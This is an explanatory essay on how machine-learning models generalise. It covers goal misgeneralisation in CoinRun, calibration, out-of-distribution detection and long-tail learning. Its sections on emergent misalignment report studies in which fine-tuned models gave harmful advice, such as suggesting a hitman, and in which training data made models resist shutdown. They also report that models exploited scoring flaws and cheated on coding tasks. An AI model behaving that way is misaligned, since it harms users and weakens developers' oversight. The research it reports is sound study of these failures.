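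An unsolved problem can sometimes be solved by combining known steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems by proposing proofs, checking them in Lean and trying again when a check failed. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report, says that its successes were concentrated in areas that already had a large library of formal results, and where the argument could be split into smaller tasks. It did not solve problems that needed extensive new theory. This is what we would expect if such systems mostly chain known steps. The checker also makes long chains much easier, since it catches an error before other steps depend on it.

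A more recent result may go further. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps describe how often prime numbers occur. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians checked all 17 million lines of the Lean proof with several programs. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

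A Lean check establishes that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. The check also doesn't show where the ideas came from. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If this proof contains new mathematics that Claude supplied, that would be evidence that Claude can do more than recombine existing ideas. In late November, mathematicians could not yet tell whether it did, because the proof was so long and rough and the announcement credited Alpöge and Claude together.

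## Do behaviours learned in training carry over to new situations?

Behaviours learned in training often carry over to new situations, but sometimes in a form that developers did not intend, and current methods only partly predict this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of failure. In a failure of capability generalisation, the model loses a skill, as when a network misses tumours on slides from another hospital. In goal misgeneralisation, the model keeps its skills but uses them for something its developers did not want. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, because a capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that can no longer act competently.

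### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and training adjusts it to earn more reward. One of their environments was CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

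Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 game levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin may still touch it on the way, so the share of coins collected can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent may have gained even that small advantage by avoiding monsters and lava.

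Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin was in a random place during training. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then went to coins anywhere in the level. Other tasks needed more variety. For example, agents trained to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on its location unless it had appeared across quite a large region during training.

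### Why the reward allowed both goals

Let $J_{\text{coin}}(\pi)$ be the average reward of an agent with behaviour $\pi$, and let $J_{\text{end}}(\pi)$ be what it would earn if the points were for reaching the end of the level. In the original training levels, reaching one meant reaching the other, so

$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi)=J_{\text{end}}(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\pi.$$

More training on these levels could not have separated the goal of running right from the goal of finding the coin. Which one the learner picked up depended on its inductive bias, as with shortcuts in image classifiers, and running right was probably easier to learn.

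Suppose the coin is moved in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the levels, and an agent that only runs right touches it by chance in a share $b$ of those. If both kinds of agent otherwise always succeed, the coin-seeking agent scores $10\,\varepsilon(1-b)$ more points per level on average. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $b=0.55$, that is 0.09 points out of 10. This advantage is under 1%, but it still favours coin-seeking during training.

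The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to run right, so the researchers made that wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. The agent had therefore learned to run right while its critic had learned to value reaching the wall, although both were trained with the same rewards for reaching the coin.

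To make the distinction between lost skills and wrong goals precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and the second over fixed rules $d$ for turning observations into actions. Each $\eta$ is a prior probability. If the agent earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. On a simple grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The researchers constructed these paths themselves and concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

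The training data can also leave the intended goal unclear. In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if they wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow behaviour can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities that the user had not asked for or been warned about.

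A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning ones contrary to its developers' intentions, to about 20% of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When one user said she was fed up with her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports a misaligned-answer rate of 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

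The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two controls that narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the original insecure answers when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Vulnerable code therefore caused misalignment only when it would harm an unsuspecting user. The number of examples also mattered, since training on 500 different ones had little effect.

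Similar effects occur with harmless data. In late 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described several in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite one in which training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. As in CoinRun, two rules fit the training data, because a model could learn either to use old names for birds or to answer like someone from that period.

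### Why the effect spreads

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, and fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens the malicious ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

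The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal signals into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed those answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features in other models. They traced these features to web documents about villains and domination.

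These experiments show that such features can cause the behaviour, but they don't explain why training strengthens them when the model could learn only to write bad code. One proposed explanation, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one.

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning removes controls that developers had added. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model reverts to its default behaviour once these controls break, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. Wang and colleagues, however, found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion of safety training cannot be the whole explanation. But that version had still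 been trained to be helpful, and fine-tuning could have damaged other parts of its training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation too. The original test had only eight questions, so they used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data:

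$$d(x)=1-\cos(h(x),\bar h),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the model computes for prompt $x$ inside one of its layers, and $\bar h$ is the average list for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer for each model and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. But the correlation was close to zero before fine-tuning, so the pattern is not simply due to some prompts tending to produce worse answers. The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

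Li and colleagues also found no such link with distance when they instructed a model to act as an evil persona. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not switch the model to one persona for every question. But a persona feature that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the training data would still fit both sets of results.

### Following instructions in new tasks and languages

Broad generalisation also makes chatbots useful. Developers fine-tune language models on examples of instructions and good responses, but they cannot include every task that users will request. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the original experiment on this method, which used 62 datasets with up to 30,000 examples from each. The researchers left out one type of task, such as translation, trained a model on the others and tested it on the missing type. The training improved large models'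 performance on the missing type but did not help small models. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks took up all of the small models' capacity.

Skills learned in one language can transfer to others. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff et al., 2022) found that fine-tuning multilingual models on English tasks also helped them perform tasks in languages that appeared in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the models when to use abilities they already had, which is easier than learning a language.

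### Training for good behaviour

A little training on good behaviour might improve a model in many areas, just as a little bad advice can make it worse in many. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

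In a harder test, the replacement conversations were all about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of them, which measures how well models avoid cheating on impossible coding tasks, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The behaviour did carry over beyond health, but a score of 0.400 still leaves much room for improvement. OpenAI ran the study on its own models and many of the evaluations were internal, so outsiders cannot easily check the full set.

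*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that narrow training on examples that follow a written set of principles made a model safer in categories of harm that the examples did not cover.

But good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. Standard alignment training made it behave safely on chat-like prompts, but it stayed misaligned on agentic tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the broader misalignment. This resembles the control with educational requests, where the same code had no wider effect once the request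 made it legitimate.

Models can also carry good behaviour over to contexts where it is wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that this happened with well-chosen examples about privacy, gender equality and physical safety. Training that reduces one problem can also worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to respond similarly to related inputs. In 108 models with implanted faults, these methods generally reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

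### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

To predict how broadly a behaviour will generalise, developers would need to know which rules fit the training data, which of those rules the pretrained model tends to learn, and how it will relate a new situation to the training examples. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) presents a related theoretical framework, whose guarantees for untested requirements depend on assumptions about how these relate to the tested ones, much as predictions for inputs the training data does not cover depend on assumptions about those inputs.

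Researchers can't reliably predict how a model will behave by reading its training data. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that mostly look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in one of eight ways, such as making it resist being shut down. They asked machine-learning researchers to name a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time.

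The model's score overstates how well it could identify the behaviour each dataset was meant to cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours. When the model missed the intended one, it usually answered that the dataset made models resist shutdown, which was true of 67% of the datasets in the test. If only the behaviour the search targeted counts as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, with 12.5% expected by chance. Some datasets also failed to produce their effect when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

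Measurements inside the model help more than descriptions of what it is being taught. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on others. If $a$ is a model's score on another value before training and $a'$ its score afterwards, the effect of an improvement is

$$G=\frac{a'-a}{1-a},$$

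which is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.25. For a decline, the denominator is $a$. Similarity between written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with these effects. Similarity between the model's internal signals when it applied the values had a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible for a measure of this kind was about 0.89.

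If developers can first fine-tune and test a few models, they can predict more. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers in one domain and tested them in others. The rates of the behaviour followed the same kind of line as accuracy in image classifiers:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}}),$$

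where $p_{\text{train}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{new}}$ the rate in the new one. To test the line, the researchers fitted it without one of the models and then predicted that model's rates. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, so predictions about the more dangerous behaviour were less reliable.

Common settings such as the learning rate mostly moved models along the line, so they reduced the spread of a behaviour only by weakening it in the training domain too. Changing which layers were trained could change the slope. For unsafe advice that spread from medical to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If $\alpha$ is −0.5 in both cases and 98% of answers in the training domain are unsafe, the first slope predicts about 79% unsafe answers in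 the new domain and the second about 60%. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour was about as common in new domains as in the training domain.

A line fitted to some models can still fail to fit another. For one pair of domains, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. Differences in pretraining may partly explain this. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differed only in the random seeds used in pretraining. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning on the same task, their generalisation accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The stage of pretraining matters too. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same training on insecure code made some saved versions of a model more misaligned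 and others slightly safer.

Some of these differences are visible before fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that in all 11 models tested, fine-tuning generalised better when it built on facts that a simple linear formula could already extract from the model's internal signals. For a behaviour such as unsafe advice, developers must still decide which new situations to test. The line between two domains also cannot be used to detect a side effect that nobody thought to measure.

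## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Models are usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but the difference is often too small to give a dependable warning. Such a warning would be valuable because developers cannot test every situation in advance, and a model that recognised an unfamiliar case could pass it to a person.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class. The softmax function then makes each class's probability proportional to $e^{z_k}$. The largest probability is the model's confidence. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

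Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes. The network was right on 72.2% of the test pictures. To measure its calibration, they sorted its $n$ answers into 15 bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|,$$

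where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and the other two terms are their accuracy and average confidence. The error was 16.5 percentage points. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 89%. One likely reason is that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident.

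A simple correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number $T$, which developers choose using held-out data. With $T=2$, scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the confidence falls from 98% to 88%, but the predicted class stays the same. Temperature scaling reduced the network's calibration error to 1.3 points.

### Calibration under shift

Temperature scaling is fitted on held-out data from the training distribution, so the correction may not suit other data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by distorting the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Calibration got worse as distortion increased, whichever method they used. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. A quarter of the distorted test sets had errors above the upper quartile.

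| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Dropout averages many predictions from one network, each made with different random parts switched off. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points. If two networks give 99% to different classes, their average gives each class about 50%, so confidence falls where the networks disagree. Doubling the width of a single network did not provide this benefit, and five networks provided most of it.

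Ensembles did best overall, but on advertising data, dropout did better once Ovadia and colleagues had replaced more than 60% of the category entries at random. Temperature scaling did worse on that data than no correction. In another test, networks trained on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria were also given DNA from 60 classes absent from their training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

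An ensemble also gives no warning if all its networks have learned the same shortcut. Rocha and colleagues report a similar failure on a pattern of ripples whose spacing changes with distance from the centre. Far from the training data, ensembles were confidently wrong on points that the correct rule could predict. Measures based on distance from the data erred the other way, rating those same points the most uncertain.

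### Confidence far from the data

Some networks become more confident the farther an input is from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU classifiers.

The simplest case has two classes whose scores are linear functions of the input. Let $w$ be the difference between their weights and $b$ the difference between their constants. If we multiply an input $x$ by $\alpha$, the probability of the first class is

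$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\,w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

If $w\cdot x=0.5$ and $b=0$, the model's confidence is 62% at $\alpha=1$, 88% at $\alpha=4$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=10$, although the larger inputs may be unlike anything in training. If $w\cdot x$ is negative, confidence in the other class grows in the same way.

Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network's scores also change linearly, so the same argument applies. Confidence therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction, the exceptions being those where two classes' scores have the same slope. Temperature scaling only delays this. With $T=2$, the input in the example must be twice as large to produce the same confidence.

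Pixel values are limited to a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But Hein and colleagues scaled up the values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then cut them back to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. Other unfamiliar images can lower a network's confidence, because predictions often drift towards an average answer.

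The researchers then trained the network to be unsure about noise, including variants chosen to make it as confident as possible. Its average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On pictures of house numbers, it fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. But on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training data, it stayed at 76.4%. Training a network to have low confidence on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore does not guarantee low confidence on others.

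### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector scores each input and flags those that score below a threshold. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study, which here shows how well the scores rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used softmax confidence as the score. The AUROC was 95% for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes, and 85% for telling handwritten digits from printed letters. The digit classifier was far too confident on the letters, averaging 92%, but the detector still worked fairly well because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. It did much worse when the difference was subtle. For a network trained on news text, the AUROC was only 61% for words from blogs.

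More complex methods do not always improve much on this baseline. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites published results, including one where an ensemble raised the AUROC from 90.6% to 93.3%. In a broader comparison by Shafaei and colleagues, the figures were 72.6% for softmax confidence and 72.8% for an ensemble.

A detector with an AUROC that sounds high can also miss many unfamiliar inputs. When Hein and colleagues used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to detect CIFAR-100 pictures, the AUROC was 85.6%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures, the detector also accepted 71.5% of the unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, it would flag about 29 of the unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct.

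Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors, because a model may classify an unusual picture correctly and misclassify one that looks ordinary. If rare cases become more common, the error rate can rise without any single input looking unfamiliar.

### When unfamiliar pictures seem more likely

Softmax confidence comes from a model trained only to separate classes. A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which estimates the probability density of whole inputs, and reject inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that this can fail badly (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018).

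"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) describes a generative model called Glow that was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested on photographs of house numbers. Its average likelihood score was 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.39 for the house numbers, where a lower number means a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore typically gave a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a picture like those it was trained on. Two other kinds of generative model also gave higher densities to the house numbers. But when Glow was trained on house numbers, it did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

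The researchers analysed a simplified version of Glow and traced the effect to the average and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's density. A bell curve shows how the variance matters. Suppose that a model treats $d$ pixel values as independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of its density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2+\text{constant}.$$

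For inputs from the model's own distribution, the sum averages $d$. For unfamiliar inputs with the same mean but a variance of 1/4, it averages $d/4$, so their log density is higher by $3d/8$ on average, or 1,152 when $d=3{,}072$. The model would almost never generate such an input, because the sum for its own samples is nearly always within a few hundred of 3,072. The density is highest at the centre, but almost all the samples lie farther out. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 pictures, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give them a higher density for the same reason. The example also explains why the effect is one-sided, since a model of the less varied data would give the more varied data a low density.

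A detector could also flag inputs whose density is unusually high. That would work in this example, but it would miss any unfamiliar input whose density is typical.

### Can detection be learned at all?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) study when an algorithm can get as close as we like to the best possible detector, given enough in-distribution data. They find a necessary condition for this and prove that, in some settings, no algorithm can do it.

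When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, an algorithm trained only on familiar inputs may be unable to find the best detector. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs all lie in the upper half of the range, the best detector flags everything there and is wrong on 25% of inputs, all of them familiar. If they all lie in the lower half, the best detector flags everything in that half instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot use them to choose between the two detectors. Whatever region it flags, its error rates in the two cases average 50%.

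Fang and Li also give conditions under which detection is learnable, and point out that some of the assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the standard by letting the amount of data needed depend on the case, rather than requiring one amount that is enough in every case. This turns several negative results into positive ones. It cannot help in the example with two worlds, because extra training data would give no information about the unfamiliar inputs.

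### Language models that do not know

A language model can express doubt through the probabilities it gives to possible answers, by stating its confidence, or by declining to answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of questions but were poorly calibrated there.

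*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) also reports evidence of an internal signal for familiarity, based on how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. By default, internal features associated with declining to answer are active, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the signal for familiar names, the model invented facts about a made-up person. The signal can also mislead without this intervention, because a model may recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he had not written.

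Models vary widely in how often they abstain. In a 2025 article on hallucination, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, answered about as many correctly (24%) and got far more wrong (75%). o4-mini would rank slightly higher on a test that counts only correct answers, because wrong guesses aren't penalised. Subtracting points for wrong answers, as in the image task where a network could abstain, would reverse the ranking.

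Models that reason better are not necessarily better at abstaining, or declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and training for reasoning made abstention worse by an average of 24%. Nobody could answer many of these questions, so the benchmark tests more than whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs. The results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

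### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

To set it up, a developer takes $n$ labelled records that the model has not trained on. For each, the developer computes $s_i$, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With 99 records and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these numbers. For a new input, the set includes every label whose own value of $s$ is no higher than the threshold. If the new record comes from the same distribution as the others, its $s$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, so

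$$\Pr\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 0.9,$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for input $x$. A poor model still meets the target, but its sets may be too large to be useful.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose 95% of cases are common and 5% are rare, and the sets contain the right answer for 92% of the common cases but only 52% of the rare ones. The average is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. If both kinds become equally frequent, it falls to 72%. The guarantee depends on a new record being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which is no longer true under a shift. Developers can restore the guarantee with importance weights if they know how the distribution has changed, but not if the shift is unknown. For a kind of input absent from the original data, the sets might never contain the right answer.

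Developers can instead monitor a model's errors in use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that raises an alarm when the average loss has clearly risen above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. If the correct label arrives after each prediction, the records are independent and the loss is bounded, the method limits the chance of a false alarm however the distribution shifts. Without labels, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty in place of its errors. The limit on false alarms then also requires, roughly, that the model does not become unsure about many more correct answers. The limit does not cover missed alarms, so a model that becomes confidently wrong may not trigger an alarm.

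## Why are rare and unprecedented cases hard for any statistical learner?

A learner has few examples of rare cases and none of unprecedented ones, and ordinary training gives little weight to the few it has. This is true of any method that learns from a sample, not only of neural networks. To do better, a learner needs examples from another source or a correct assumption about how unseen cases relate to seen ones.

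### How little a rare case weighs

Ordinary training (ERM) minimises an average. If cases of kind $k$ have frequency $p_k$ and average loss $L_k$, the risk is

$$R=\sum_k p_k L_k.$$

If the average loss is the error rate, a kind of case that makes up one in a million inputs adds only a millionth to that loss, even if the model gets every such case wrong. Lowering the error rate on common cases from 2% to 1.999% reduces the average loss about ten times as much as eliminating every error on the rare kind.

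A model may still do well on rare cases. A network large enough to fit every training record can fit the rare ones without fitting the common ones less well. Cross-entropy loss also has no upper limit, rising from 2.3 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 10% to 13.8 when the probability is one in a million. Rare cases can therefore make up most of the remaining loss late in training, when the loss on common cases is close to zero. But a dataset of 100,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million kind of case, and no choice of loss function can help with that.

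Rare and unprecedented cases matter because there can be so many kinds of them. If 100,000 kinds each have a frequency of one in a million, this "long tail" of kinds makes up 10% of all cases.

### Estimating what the data lack

The probability that the next case will be of a kind absent from the data is called the missing mass. We can estimate it by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. This is the Good–Turing estimate, from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. If a naturalist has recorded 10,000 insects and 800 species appear exactly once, the estimate is 800/10,000, or an 8% chance that the next insect will belong to a species not yet on the list.

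To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the 10,000 insects at random. There is an 8% chance that it is the only one of its species, in which case the other 9,999 records do not contain that species. In symbols, if species $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected missing mass after $n$ observations is

$$M_n=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

The chance that species $i$ appears exactly once is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding these chances up and dividing by $n$ gives $M_{n-1}$, which is almost the same as $M_n$ when $n$ is large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites proofs that the estimate is usually within roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of the true value, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 observations, that is about one percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

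The estimate does not identify the missing species. It is also valid only if the next insects come from the same distribution, so it gives no information about a different forest. A model may still classify a new species correctly, for instance if its task is only to decide whether an insect has wings.

### Why an accurate learner memorises

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that a learner is less accurate on long-tailed data if it ignores examples that resemble no others, even though any such example could be a fluke. In his model, the data come from many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed in one kind of setting, and the learner does not know in advance how common each is. An example that is the only one of its kind among $n$ may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about $1/n$, in which case remembering its label will help with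 later cases. It may also come from a subpopulation so rare that the label will hardly ever matter. The learner cannot tell which is true from a single example, so it has to memorise the useless labels along with the useful ones.

Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model is likely to get the example right after training on it but unlikely to do so after training on everything else. His main result is

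$$\mathrm{err}(A)\ge \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples that } A \text{ gets wrong}],$$

where $\mathrm{err}(A)$ is the expected error rate of learner $A$ on new cases, $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest that any learner could achieve, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. If a learner memorised none of these examples, its accuracy would fall by up to 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, it would guess one label in ten correctly, so the loss would be about 7 points. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17%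 of new cases also belong to subpopulations with no training example. Even the best learner can only guess their labels, so its error rate is about 15%.

Differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect a model, makes this kind of memorisation almost impossible. Feldman cites networks that classified 82.7% of house-number photographs correctly when trained with privacy and 92.8% when trained without it. The gap fits the theory, but private training also adds random noise, which could lower accuracy by itself.

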